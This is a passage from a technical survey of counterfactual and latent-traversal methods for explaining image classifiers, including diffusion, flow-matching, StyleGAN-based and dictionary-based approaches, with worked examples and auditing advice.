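If the classifier is linear in the latent code, a formula can replace the search. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built a VAE with such a classifier. The model learns a prototype for each class, which is the mean of that class's codes, and classifies an image mainly by how close its code is to each prototype. With two classes that have the same spread, the logit is $w^\top z + b$, and the nearest code with any requested logit $\delta$ is

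$$z^\delta = z + \kappa\,\bar{w}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta - w^\top z - b}{w^\top \bar{w}}.$$

For ordinary Euclidean distance, $\bar{w} = w$. The researchers also tried $\bar{w} = \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each latent coordinate, so that changes to coordinates that vary widely count for less.

Suppose $w = (2, 1)$, $b = -1$ and $z = (1, 0.5)$. The logit is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. To lower the probability to 0.05, the auditor requests a logit of $\delta = -2.94$. With Euclidean distance, the new code is $(-0.78, -0.39)$. If the variances are 1 and 4, the second version gives $(-0.11, -1.72)$, which puts most of the change into the more variable number.

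The formula gives the exact logit for a code, but the user sees the image generated from that code. Encoding the image again gives a slightly different code, and so a different probability. Haselhoff and colleagues added a training loss to reduce this mismatch. They then requested images with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and classified the results. The correlation between requested and actual probabilities was 0.95 for handwritten zeros and ones, and 0.82 for smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

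They also moved codes straight towards the prototype of the other class. This changes the image more but shows what the model treats as typical. In the smile classifier, both prototypes looked female, which the nearest counterfactuals had not revealed. The classifier was right for 91.1% of women and 89.9% of men, a gap smaller than the amount by which accuracy for men varied between training runs.

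Haselhoff and colleagues' method can explain only the classifier built into its VAE. It is therefore more useful to a developer who is still choosing a model than to an auditor who has to examine an existing one.

### Adding noise, then denoising towards another class

With a diffusion model, the search usually starts from a partly noised photograph. The noise erases detail but leaves the broad layout. As the model removes the noise, it fills in new detail, which classifier guidance steers towards the other class. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

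To avoid running the classifier on noisy images, DiME, a method by Guillaume Jeanneret, Loïc Simon and Frédéric Jurie (2022), denoises a copy of the image completely at every step and computes the gradient on the clean copy. Starting 60 steps away from a clean image, this takes $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps for the copies alone. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step instead:

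$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\hat\varepsilon$ is the noise the network predicts, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the original. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of roughly 20-fold.

ACE, a 2023 method from the team that developed DiME, alters an image with an adversarial attack on the classifier and passes the result through the diffusion model's denoising process. Denoising tends to remove patterns that don't occur in real photographs, so the changes that survive are more likely to be meaningful. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) reports that ACE also penalises distance from the original and uses inpainting at the end to limit the number of changes.

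Another method, DVCE, steers the image with both the target model and a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, ran DVCE without the target model and got very similar images. DVCE's images may therefore reflect the second classifier more than the target model.

LDCE needs no second classifier. It encodes the photograph with a pretrained latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a compressed code instead of in the pixels. LDCE first adds noise to the code. At each denoising step, it then estimates the clean code, decodes it into an image, and computes the gradients of the classification loss and of the distance from the original.

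LDCE then filters the classifier's gradient. The diffusion model can predict the noise with or without the target class as input, and the difference between the two predictions points towards what the diffusion model associates with that class. At each position in the latent grid, LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient and sets the gradient to zero there if the angle between them is too large.

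Schrodi and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the means and spreads of features that a pretrained network extracts from generated and real images. The filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 (lower is better), but the flip rate, the share of attempts that changed the decision, fell from 98.4% to 83.1%.

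The filter may also hide features that an auditor is looking for. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird species by the feeder the bird often sits on. If the generator doesn't associate feeders with that species, LDCE may delete the part of the gradient that would have added a feeder to the image. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the target model's signal, and suggest generating several counterfactuals from different random noise.

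They also used LDCE to find errors that they could confirm without a generator. ResNet-50 had mistaken a young bald eagle for a kite, and the counterfactual for "bald eagle" gave the bird a white head and tail, which eagles develop only as adults. ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the photographs of young bald eagles that the researchers collected from the internet. For an age classifier, the counterfactuals added glasses to make people look older. When the researchers used a separate editing model to add glasses to photographs of young people, the classifier's output moved 7.6% towards "old".

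### Flow matching and ready-made generators

Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity, the direction in which a partly noisy image or code should move to become a clean one. In October 2026, two groups used flow matching for counterfactuals in very different ways.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the photograph's code with noise in the ratio 60 to 40 and returns to a clean code in 20 steps. At each step it compares the generator's velocity $v$ with $u$, the direction that makes the classifier more likely to predict the target class. If the cosine of the angle between them is negative, CLEAR reduces only the part of $u$ that points against $v$. It removes all of that part if the cosine is −0.5 or lower, and a proportional share otherwise. For example, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (-0.28, 0.96)$, the cosine is −0.28, so CLEAR removes $0.28/0.5 = 56\%$ of the opposing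 part, which leaves about $(-0.12, 0.96)$.

CLEAR also limits changes to a region of the image, which it selects using a heat map of the target model. For smiles, this region covers about 5% of the pixels before CLEAR widens it slightly. CLEAR updates the region at each step and, at the end, copies the original pixels back everywhere outside it. An unchanged background is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores it.

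CLEAR flipped 99.6% of smile decisions on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, with an FID of 2.18, compared with 13.6 for the text-guided version of LDCE. Copying original pixels lowers the FID by itself, because those pixels come from real photographs. The gap was smaller on sFID, a variant meant to correct for this, where CLEAR scored 17.4 and LDCE scored 25.8. CLEAR ran 58 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest earlier method in the speed test. It had a lower FID than every other latent method on all three pairs of ImageNet classes tested, but RCSB, which works on pixels, had an even lower FID.

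The CLEAR and LDCE papers disagree about how much a counterfactual should change the image. Both report a similarity score between the original and the counterfactual, computed with the same kind of network. In the CLEAR paper, Zeng and colleagues treat a high score as good because the image stayed close to the original, while in the LDCE paper, Schrodi and colleagues treat a low score as good because the method changed something meaningful.

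CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, trains a flow that turns images of one class directly into images of another, without adding noise to the input. It trains on pairs of images with similar VAE codes. A second loss favours changed images that the target model assigns to the new class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, CounterFlow flipped every decision, while FastDiME flipped 16% and needed about 900 times as much computation per image. The other test used handwritten digits.

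When Sevellec and colleagues removed the second loss, 68.9% of the images still reached the target class, so much of the transformation comes from how the classes look in the data, not from the classifier's gradient. In most of the examples shown, the label changed early in the transformation, and the remaining steps made the image a more convincing member of the new class. The final image is usually well past the decision boundary, so the auditor should also look at the first image with the new label.

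SCE-LITE-HQ uses Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for microscope images of tissue, without retraining either generator. Zeid and Bender train a smoothed copy of the target classifier and use the copy's gradients, which are less noisy than the original's. Distance penalties and a mask keep most of the image fixed, and a second mask makes the next counterfactual change a different region.

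In a test on blond hair, using the smoothed copy's gradients raised the "non-adversarial rate" from 44.4% to 86.7%. This rate is the share of successful flips that also change a smoothed classifier's prediction, so it favours methods that follow such a classifier's gradients. A separate test on tissue images avoids this problem. The researchers selected training images so that malignant samples came from one hospital and benign samples from another, then used counterfactuals to retrain the classifier. Retraining with SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, compared with 22.2% for the next best method, SCE.

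SCE-LITE-HQ also works on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, it revealed that a classifier for blond hair had learned to associate it with blue eyes, which FastDiME missed at lower resolution.

| Method | Starting point | How the classifier's gradient enters | What limits other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Partly noised image | Through a fully denoised copy at each step | Limited starting noise |
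| ACE | Original image | Through an adversarial attack that the diffusion model cleans up | Distance penalty, inpainting |
| LDCE | Partly noised code | Through a decoded estimate, after filtering | Distance penalty |
| CLEAR | Partly noised code | As an addition to the velocity, after weakening any conflict | Heat-map mask, original pixels |
| CounterFlow | Original image | Only while the flow is training | Training on similar pairs |
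| SCE-LITE-HQ | Partly noised code | Through a smoothed copy of the classifier | Distance penalties, mask |

### Why distances in a latent space mislead

In a latent space, one step may turn an animal's head while another of the same length slightly darkens its nose. Plain gradient descent doesn't account for this difference. It treats the space as flat, so a step of a given length counts the same in every direction and at every point.

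Suppose that, near the latent code of a cat image, raising the first latent number by 1 turns the cat's head, changes the image by 50 units of pixel distance, and lowers the classification loss by 10. Raising the second by 1 darkens the muzzle, changes the image by 5 units, and lowers the loss by 2. Plain gradient descent moves in the direction $(10, 2)$, so it mostly turns the head. But darkening the muzzle lowers the loss more per unit of pixel distance, by 0.4 compared with 0.2 for turning the head.

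The pullback metric corrects for this by measuring a small latent step by the change it makes to the image. Let $J_g(z)$ be the matrix that shows how much each pixel changes per unit of each latent number, and let $G_X$ define how we measure distance between images. The metric is

$$G_Z(z) = J_g(z)^\top\, G_X\, J_g(z),$$

and the squared length of a small step $v$ is $v^\top G_Z(z)\,v$. For pixel distance, $G_X$ is the identity matrix. If the two changes to the cat don't overlap, $G_Z$ has 2,500 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

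Paraskevas Pegios and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradient by the inverse of this matrix before each step. For the cat, the direction becomes $(0.004, 0.08)$, which mostly darkens the muzzle. Moving in this direction lowers the loss by 0.45 per unit of change in the image, compared with 0.21 for the plain gradient.

How well this correction works depends on how distance between images is measured. A capable generator can produce many slightly different, realistic versions of the same cat's fur, and the classifier may label one of them a dog. Such an image is an on-manifold adversarial example, meaning that it looks like a real photograph but has no meaningful change to justify the new label. Pixel distance places these images very close to the original, so the corrected search still finds them. Pegios and colleagues also tried measuring distance with the classifier's own features, but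 those are also easy to manipulate with adversarial changes.

Zaher and colleagues define the data manifold as the set of images that the generator can produce, yet they also describe some generated images as off the manifold. The second usage makes sense only if "off the manifold" means that an image doesn't look like real data.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

In January 2026, Zaher and colleagues proposed a method that uses a different distance and searches for a whole path instead of a single code. The path is a geodesic, the shortest route between two points under a given metric. Long-distance flight routes are a familiar example: they look curved on a flat map but are the shortest way over the globe. For a path $\gamma(t)$ through the latent space, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, the length is

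$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top\, G_Z(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt.$$

The distance between images comes from the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial examples, so visible changes count for more than invisible patterns. In practice, the method represents the path by a row of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ and minimises an energy:

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\bigl\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\|^2.$$

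Here $h_k$ gives the features in layer $k$, and $w_k$ prevents large layers from dominating. Because the differences are squared, the energy is lowest when the image changes evenly along the path. If a feature must change by 10 over two steps, two changes of 5 give $25 + 25 = 50$, while changes of 9 and 1 give $81 + 1 = 82$.

The first phase finds a path to a real example of the target class:

1. Encode the original, say a cat, and any photograph of a dog.
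2. Place codes at equal intervals on the straight line between them.
3. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between for 200 steps to lower the energy.

The second phase brings the dog closer to the cat:

1. Release the dog's end of the path and minimise $E + \lambda\,\ell(f(g(z_T)), y')$ for 300 steps.
2. Start with $\lambda = 0.0001$ and multiply it by 5 every 50 steps.
3. At the same intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the cat but that the target model already labels "dog". Make it the new end, and add codes in between to restore the original number.

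The gradual increase in $\lambda$ matters. When Zaher and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.0001, only 37% of the final images still had the target label. When they kept it at 4.0, 87% did, but the images differed much more from the originals. With the gradual increase, 95% had the target label, and the changes were moderate.

### The test on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues compared five methods on AFHQ, a set of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Each method used the same StyleGAN2 generator and encoder and took 500 optimisation steps to change the predictions of standard VGG-19 classifiers.

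| Method | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Distance-free descent | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Pullback metric, pixel distance | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Pullback metric, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesics | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

Robust FID uses the same formula as FID, but takes the features from a network trained to resist adversarial examples. It compares the counterfactuals with real training images of the target class, and a lower score is better.

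The semantic margin measures whether a counterfactual is closer to real images of its new class or to images of other classes. It uses the 16 nearest training images from the target class and the 16 nearest from other classes, with distances measured in the features of a robust network. The margin is the mean distance to the images from other classes minus the mean distance to those from the target class. A "dog" at a mean distance of 5.20 from the nearest dogs and 4.72 from the nearest other animals has a margin of −0.48, which is the average for REVISE.

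REVISE has the best flip rate, but its negative margin means that its "dogs" were, on average, still closer to other animals. The examples in the paper look almost unchanged.

One objection is that both measures use the same kind of robust features that the geodesic method optimises. Zaher and colleagues computed the measures with a robust Inception-V3 that was not used in the search. This rules out overfitting to one network, but two networks with similar training may still score images similarly. The geodesic method also has the lowest ordinary FID, though by a smaller margin: the next best method's score is 1.5 times as high, compared with 3.1 times on robust FID. The paper includes no human ratings.

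The geodesic method starts from a real photograph of the target class and moves towards the original, while the others start from the original. This makes it easier for the geodesic method to end up among images of real dogs. The exact numbers are uncertain too, since the paper reports a margin of 0.42 and a robust FID of 7.1 for the method's default settings in another experiment. Both sets of figures are still better than those of the other four methods.

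The robust network determines which changes count as small, so the geodesic method avoids subtle patterns even if the target model relies on them. An auditor may prefer this method for learning which visible features separate cats from dogs for this classifier, but would learn more from REVISE about how little it takes to fool the classifier.

### Choosing the settings and recognising failures

The first step is to choose a generator. Training StyleGAN2 on AFHQ took about 140 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. A ready-made diffusion model avoids this training time but may perform poorly on specialised images such as medical scans. Any generator can add changes that reflect its biases.

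Before searching, the auditor should encode the photograph, decode it without changes, and check that the target model's logit stays about the same. It also helps to try several noise levels with diffusion methods and several target photographs with geodesics. Zaher and colleagues used 15 dog photographs as targets for each cat, and the resulting counterfactuals differed from each other only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs did.

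The choice of distance should match the purpose of the audit. Pixel distance preserves the background but allows invisible changes. Distance between robust features favours visible changes, but Zaher and colleagues trust it most when the images resemble those the robust network was trained on. Their network was trained on ImageNet photographs, so an auditor of X-rays would need to check the distance first or train another network.

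A logit or probability makes a better stopping rule than a label. Stopping at a probability of 0.51 shows a minimal change, while stopping at 0.95 exaggerates the change and makes it easier to see. Saving both images takes almost no extra work.

On one H100, a 512-by-512 image took 1.6 minutes with distance-free descent, 3.4 with the geodesic method and 5.7 with the pullback metric and pixel distance. A thousand counterfactuals would take about 57 hours with the geodesic method. An auditor can try a faster method first and use geodesics where the faster method's results are hard to interpret.

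Failed searches often change the label anyway, so someone has to look at the images:

- **No visible change.** The search has probably found an adversarial example. Enlarging the difference between the two images shows whether it is scattered texture or a recognisable feature. Smoothed gradients, a robust distance or more starting noise may help.
- **A different subject.** The new image has the right class but another pose, face or background. The search may have used too much noise, lacked a distance term or continued long after the label changed. The image doesn't show which of the many differences mattered.
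- **Distorted anatomy.** In the AFHQ and face experiments, distance-free descent produced misaligned eyes and a stretched face with a deformed chin. The code has probably moved to a region where the generator works badly. Smaller steps or a better generator may help, but the auditor should discard the image, because the classifier may have responded to the distortion.

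## Moving along one latent direction at a time to find the attributes a model uses

A latent traversal tests one attribute across many images, so it can support a statement such as "adding glasses raises this age classifier's logit by 1.5 on average". A counterfactual search may change anything in an image, so an auditor still has to work out which changes mattered.

Suppose that statement is true, that grey hair adds another 1.0 to the logit, and that the classifier ignores wrinkles. A search for an older-looking version of a young face may add all three attributes, because grey hair and wrinkles usually occur together in the photographs used to train the generator. The logit would then rise by 2.5, but a viewer couldn't tell from the image that the wrinkles had no effect. Traversing the latent direction for each attribute separately would show increases of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.

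### One knob that changes everything

Two methods from 2019 gave the auditor a single knob for all attributes together. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a photograph memorable. Their target model was MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember an image, and their generator was BigGAN, which makes images of a chosen class. They looked for a direction $\theta$ in BigGAN's latent space such that moving a code by $\alpha\theta$ changes the MemNet score by $\alpha$:

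$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(A(G(z+\alpha\theta, y)) - A(G(z,y)) - \alpha\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $A$ is MemNet, $G$ the generator, $z$ a latent code and $y$ the image class. Training used 400,000 random codes, each with a random $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5. On new images, raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 raised the mean score by 0.068, about two thirds of the requested amount.

As $\alpha$ rose, the main object became larger, rounder and more central, the background became simpler, and the colours became brighter and redder. To test whether $\alpha$ also affected people's memory, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed participants a stream of images and asked them to press a key whenever an image repeated. According to the fitted model, raising $\alpha$ from −0.2 to 0.2 roughly doubled the odds that someone would recognise a repeated image.

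That result doesn't show which of the changes helped. The researchers therefore learned another direction that enlarges the object, and chose a range of steps that gave similar changes in size. Over this range, the odds of recognition rose by only about 19%. So size matters on its own, but it seems to account for a small part of the effect.

*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) extends GANalyze to find several directions for the same property. Its method raised the memorability score by 0.90 per unit of $\alpha$, compared with 0.52 for GANalyze. But a steeper slope doesn't make a direction easier to interpret, and taking longer steps per unit of $\alpha$ along the same direction would also steepen the slope.

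GANalyze could only edit images that the generator had made. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) added an encoder so that their method could edit real photographs. The user chooses a change $\delta$ in the target model's probability, and a conditional GAN, which takes the desired outcome as an extra input, produces the altered image. The method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins. With ten bins, a photograph with a probability of 0.25 is in the third, and a request for +0.5 sets the generator's target to the eighth.

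Training enforces three properties:

- **Realism.** A discriminator compares the altered images with real ones.
- **Compatibility with the target model.** A loss penalises any gap between the requested probability and the one the target model gives.
- **Self-consistency.** A request for no change must return the original photograph, and reversing a change must restore it.

A generator can change ten attributes together and still produce a realistic, reversible image to which the classifier assigns the right probability. The images then change smoothly from one class to the other, showing where the classifier's output changes but not which attribute changes it. Singla's team later revised the method for medical images.

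### Training a generator around the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021), by Oran Lang, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues, introduced StylEx, which tests attributes one by one. It builds on an observation by Zongze Wu, Dani Lischinski and Eli Shechtman that single style numbers in StyleGAN2 often control single visible attributes. An ordinary StyleGAN2 may lack the attributes that matter to a particular classifier, however, because the classifier plays no part in its training. StylEx therefore trains a new generator for each classifier:

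1. The encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code $w$.
2. The target model classifies the photograph, and the training program appends its output $C(x)$ to the code.
3. Learned weighted sums turn this longer list into style numbers, or style coordinates, and the generator turns those into an image $x'$.
4. The training program computes the loss and updates the encoder, generator and discriminator. The target model stays fixed.

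The loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ rewards realistic images. The regularisation term $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ encourages equal steps in the code to change the image by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ compares $x'$ with $x$ by their pixels, by a measure of perceptual similarity, and by the codes the encoder gives them.

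The classifier loss, $\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}(C(x')\,\|\,C(x))$, measures how much the target model's output differs between the original image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$. If the model gives the original a probability of 0.9 and the reconstruction 0.85, the loss is 0.01. If the reconstruction loses the decisive detail and gets only 0.5, the loss is 0.51. The generator therefore has to reproduce small details that affect the classifier, even if they cover few pixels. The loss also rewards reproducing details that people can't see, so someone has to check that the resulting attributes are visible and make sense.

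### How AttFind chooses the attributes

A trained StyleGAN2 has thousands of style coordinates. The StylEx team's search procedure, AttFind, looks for those that push images towards a class $y$. It starts with images that the target model assigns to another class:

1. Raise and lower each coordinate in each image, and record how much the logit for $y$ changes.
2. Average the changes over the images, separately for raising and lowering.
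3. Reject any coordinate for which both averages are positive.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold $t$, since this coordinate is enough to explain it.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until there are enough coordinates or no images are left.

Suppose the class is "dog", the threshold is 2, and four photographs of cats give these changes in the "dog" logit:

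| Change | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Drooping ears | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Larger pupils | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

AttFind selects the open mouth and removes cats 1 and 2. For the other two cats, larger pupils raise the logit by 1.5 on average and drooping ears by only 0.3, so AttFind selects the pupils next. Removing the explained images helps it find attributes that matter only for some photographs. But the removal also distorts the ranking, because the ears now appear to matter little, although they raise the logit by an average of 1.3 over all four cats. An auditor should recompute the averages on the full set of images before reporting them.

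Now suppose that another coordinate controls background brightness. Brightening the background raises the "dog" logit by 1.8 on average, and darkening it raises the logit by 1.6. AttFind rejects this coordinate because both directions raise the logit, even though its effect is larger than that of the open mouth. An increase in both directions often means that the edit damages the image, but a classifier could really respond to any unusual exposure, and AttFind would miss that.

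StylEx has two strategies for explaining a single photograph. One of them, independent selection, tests each attribute separately on that photograph and shows the ones with the largest effects. For one face, it found five attributes that each changed the predicted age considerably, and these differed from the attributes with the largest average effects.

Subset selection builds a combination of attributes by changing the most influential one, keeping that change, and adding whichever attribute then has the most influence, until the label flips. With ten attributes, this takes at most 55 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,023. In one photograph of a diseased leaf, three attributes had small effects separately but together changed the label to "healthy".

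This step-by-step search can fail when evidence is redundant. If a classifier labels a face "old" whenever it has glasses or grey hair, removing only one of them from a face with both has no effect, just as hiding one of two dogs had none. The first step therefore provides no basis for choosing either attribute.

### Do people recognise the attributes, and do they flip decisions?

The StylEx team tested with volunteers whether the attributes were recognisable. Each participant watched two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For comparison, the team used Wu and colleagues' procedure, which takes an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes.

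In a second test, the team changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the target model's label flipped. They also tested AttFind with an ordinary StyleGAN2 to measure the effect of the classifier-specific training.

| Classifier | Correct answers, StylEx | Correct answers, Wu | Flips, StylEx | Flips, AttFind with ordinary generator | Flips, Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
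| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cat species | not tested | not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The methods in the last two columns both use an ordinary generator but select coordinates differently. For perceived age, selecting coordinates by their effect on the classifier flipped 93.0% of the decisions, while selecting them by the difference between classes flipped 16.9%. An attribute can therefore differ clearly between young and old faces but have little influence on the classifier.

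Training the generator for a specific classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas. Without this training, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier labelled "healthy", so no edit could change the label. Lang and colleagues later used StylEx on medical images, including the eye photographs in which eyeliner affected the haemoglobin prediction.

For cats and dogs, changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the decisions, and it took forty to flip 94%. The StylEx team attributes this to the large visual differences between the two species. An explanation with forty parts is of little use to most people, so traversals work best when a few attributes account for most of the decision.

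In another part of the study, participants described each attribute in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. All participants used a common word for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of those chosen by Wu and colleagues' procedure. Neither part of the study included retinal images, where the training mattered most, although the top retinal attributes matched known signs of disease.

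### When one direction changes two attributes

The volunteers' answers are evidence against entanglement, where one latent direction changes several attributes. If a direction adds glasses and half a unit of wrinkles, and the age logit rises by 1.5, the rise could come entirely from the glasses or entirely from the wrinkles, at 3.0 per unit.

A second direction with a different mixture of the two attributes can show which one raises the logit. Suppose this direction adds glasses and removes half a unit of wrinkles, and the logit again rises by 1.5. If the two effects add up, glasses account for the whole increase. The auditor has to measure both attributes in the generated images, for example with separate classifiers. Goetschalckx and colleagues similarly measured object size with a network that outlines objects.

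A generator without entanglement would be better. Many researchers hoped that a model could learn one number per attribute from unlabelled images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data.

Their theorem concerns a code $z$ of at least two numbers that vary independently. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every number in $f(z)$ depends on every number in $z$. Formally, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$.

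A simple case is a generator of skin lesions with two latent numbers, $z_1$ for darkness and $z_2$ for size, each drawn from a standard bell curve. Define

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator could take $\hat z$, convert it back to $z$, and draw the same lesions with the same frequencies. Raising one number makes a lesion darker in the first generator, but both darker and larger in the second. We cannot tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, which of the two codes is disentangled. For bell curves, the conversion between the codes is a rotation, but the theorem also covers distributions that look different after rotation, such as uniform ones.

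The theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice. Real images may have a structure that a suitable network design can exploit, and StyleGAN2's style coordinates may be an example. Labels can also show which code is right.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods based on VAEs, seven simple datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and its main setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. None of the scores they could compute without labels reliably identified the good models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. An auditor therefore has to check the particular generator, because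 a method described as "disentangled" may not have produced directions that each change only one attribute.

### A dictionary of directions

StylEx needs a new GAN for every classifier. In October 2026, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues) proposed DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder), which can reuse the same parts for many classifiers. It starts with a frozen encoder, usually a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a diffusion model learns to turn embeddings back into images.

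The embedding doesn't record every detail, so DiDAE also stores the noise that the diffusion model needs to rebuild the photograph. This noise carries much of the pose, layout and texture. Decoding the noise with the original embedding returns the original image, while using an edited embedding changes mainly what the edit affects.

A dictionary supplies the directions for these edits. DiDAE can use any set of directions, and Bender and colleagues tested three ways of finding them.

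If the training images have attribute labels, orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions $\Omega$ whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. It minimises $\|Z\Omega - S\|^2$, where $Z$ holds the embeddings and $S$ the labels. This problem has a closed-form solution.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, without using labels. On synthetic images of a small square, SVD separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed its horizontal and vertical positions. This is the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. The positions vary in similar ways, so SVD can't use their variance to choose between one pair of axes and a rotated pair.

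A sparse autoencoder, which researchers also use on language models, learns more directions than the embedding has dimensions but uses only a few of them for each image. Bender and colleagues tested one on images that each showed about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. In their examples, switching off one direction erased one number and left its neighbours intact.

### How far to move

A long enough step in almost any direction would change the decision, but the resulting embedding might no longer correspond to a realistic image. To avoid this, DiDAE finds the lowest and highest coefficients for each direction across a set of validation images, and moves the coefficient to one end of that range.

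To choose the end, DiDAE approximates the classifier's score by a linear function of the embedding, $P(z) = w^\top z + b$. If $v_k$ is a direction of length 1, a step $\delta$ along it changes the score by $\delta\,w^\top v_k$. The step that would land exactly on the decision boundary is

$$\delta_k^\star = -\frac{P(z)}{w^\top v_k}.$$

For a score of 1.2 and an alignment $w^\top v_k$ of 0.3, the step required to bring the score to zero is $-1.2/0.3 = -4$. If the observed range allows a step of only −2.5, the score falls to $1.2 - 0.75 = 0.45$, so this edit cannot flip the decision. If the range allows −6, DiDAE takes the full step of −6, and the score falls to −0.6. The resulting image shows a strong version of the attribute rather than the smallest change that flips the label.

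If moving along one direction is not enough, DiDAE can move along two at once. In the example, a second direction that lowers the score by another 0.5 would take it from 0.45 to −0.05.

These limits only roughly indicate what is realistic. A single unusual validation image can set the end of a range, and a coefficient within its own range may still form an impossible combination with the others. The linear score is also an approximation, unless the classifier is a linear function of the same embedding.

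### Counting only verified flips

A public dictionary may contain thousands of directions, most of them irrelevant to a given classifier. DiDAE ranks them in four steps:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the dictionary coefficients, with a lasso penalty that sets most weights to zero. The directions with other weights are the candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, use the boundary formula to skip edits that are too short.
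3. Decode the remaining edits into images and run the real classifier on them.
4. Encode each new image again. Count a verified flip only if the label changed and the intended coefficient moved the intended way.

The last two steps can change the ranking substantially. To test the method, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using images filtered so that water jets appeared only with fireboats. The water-jet direction produced 444 flips in the linear approximation, 109 in the real classifier and 92 after verification, which put it first. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" came second in the approximation with 309 flips, but only 4 survived verification.

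The researchers had used the water-jet direction to filter the images, so they knew the dictionary contained the shortcut. The test shows that the ranking can find a shortcut that is in the dictionary, but not how often a dictionary contains the shortcut that matters.

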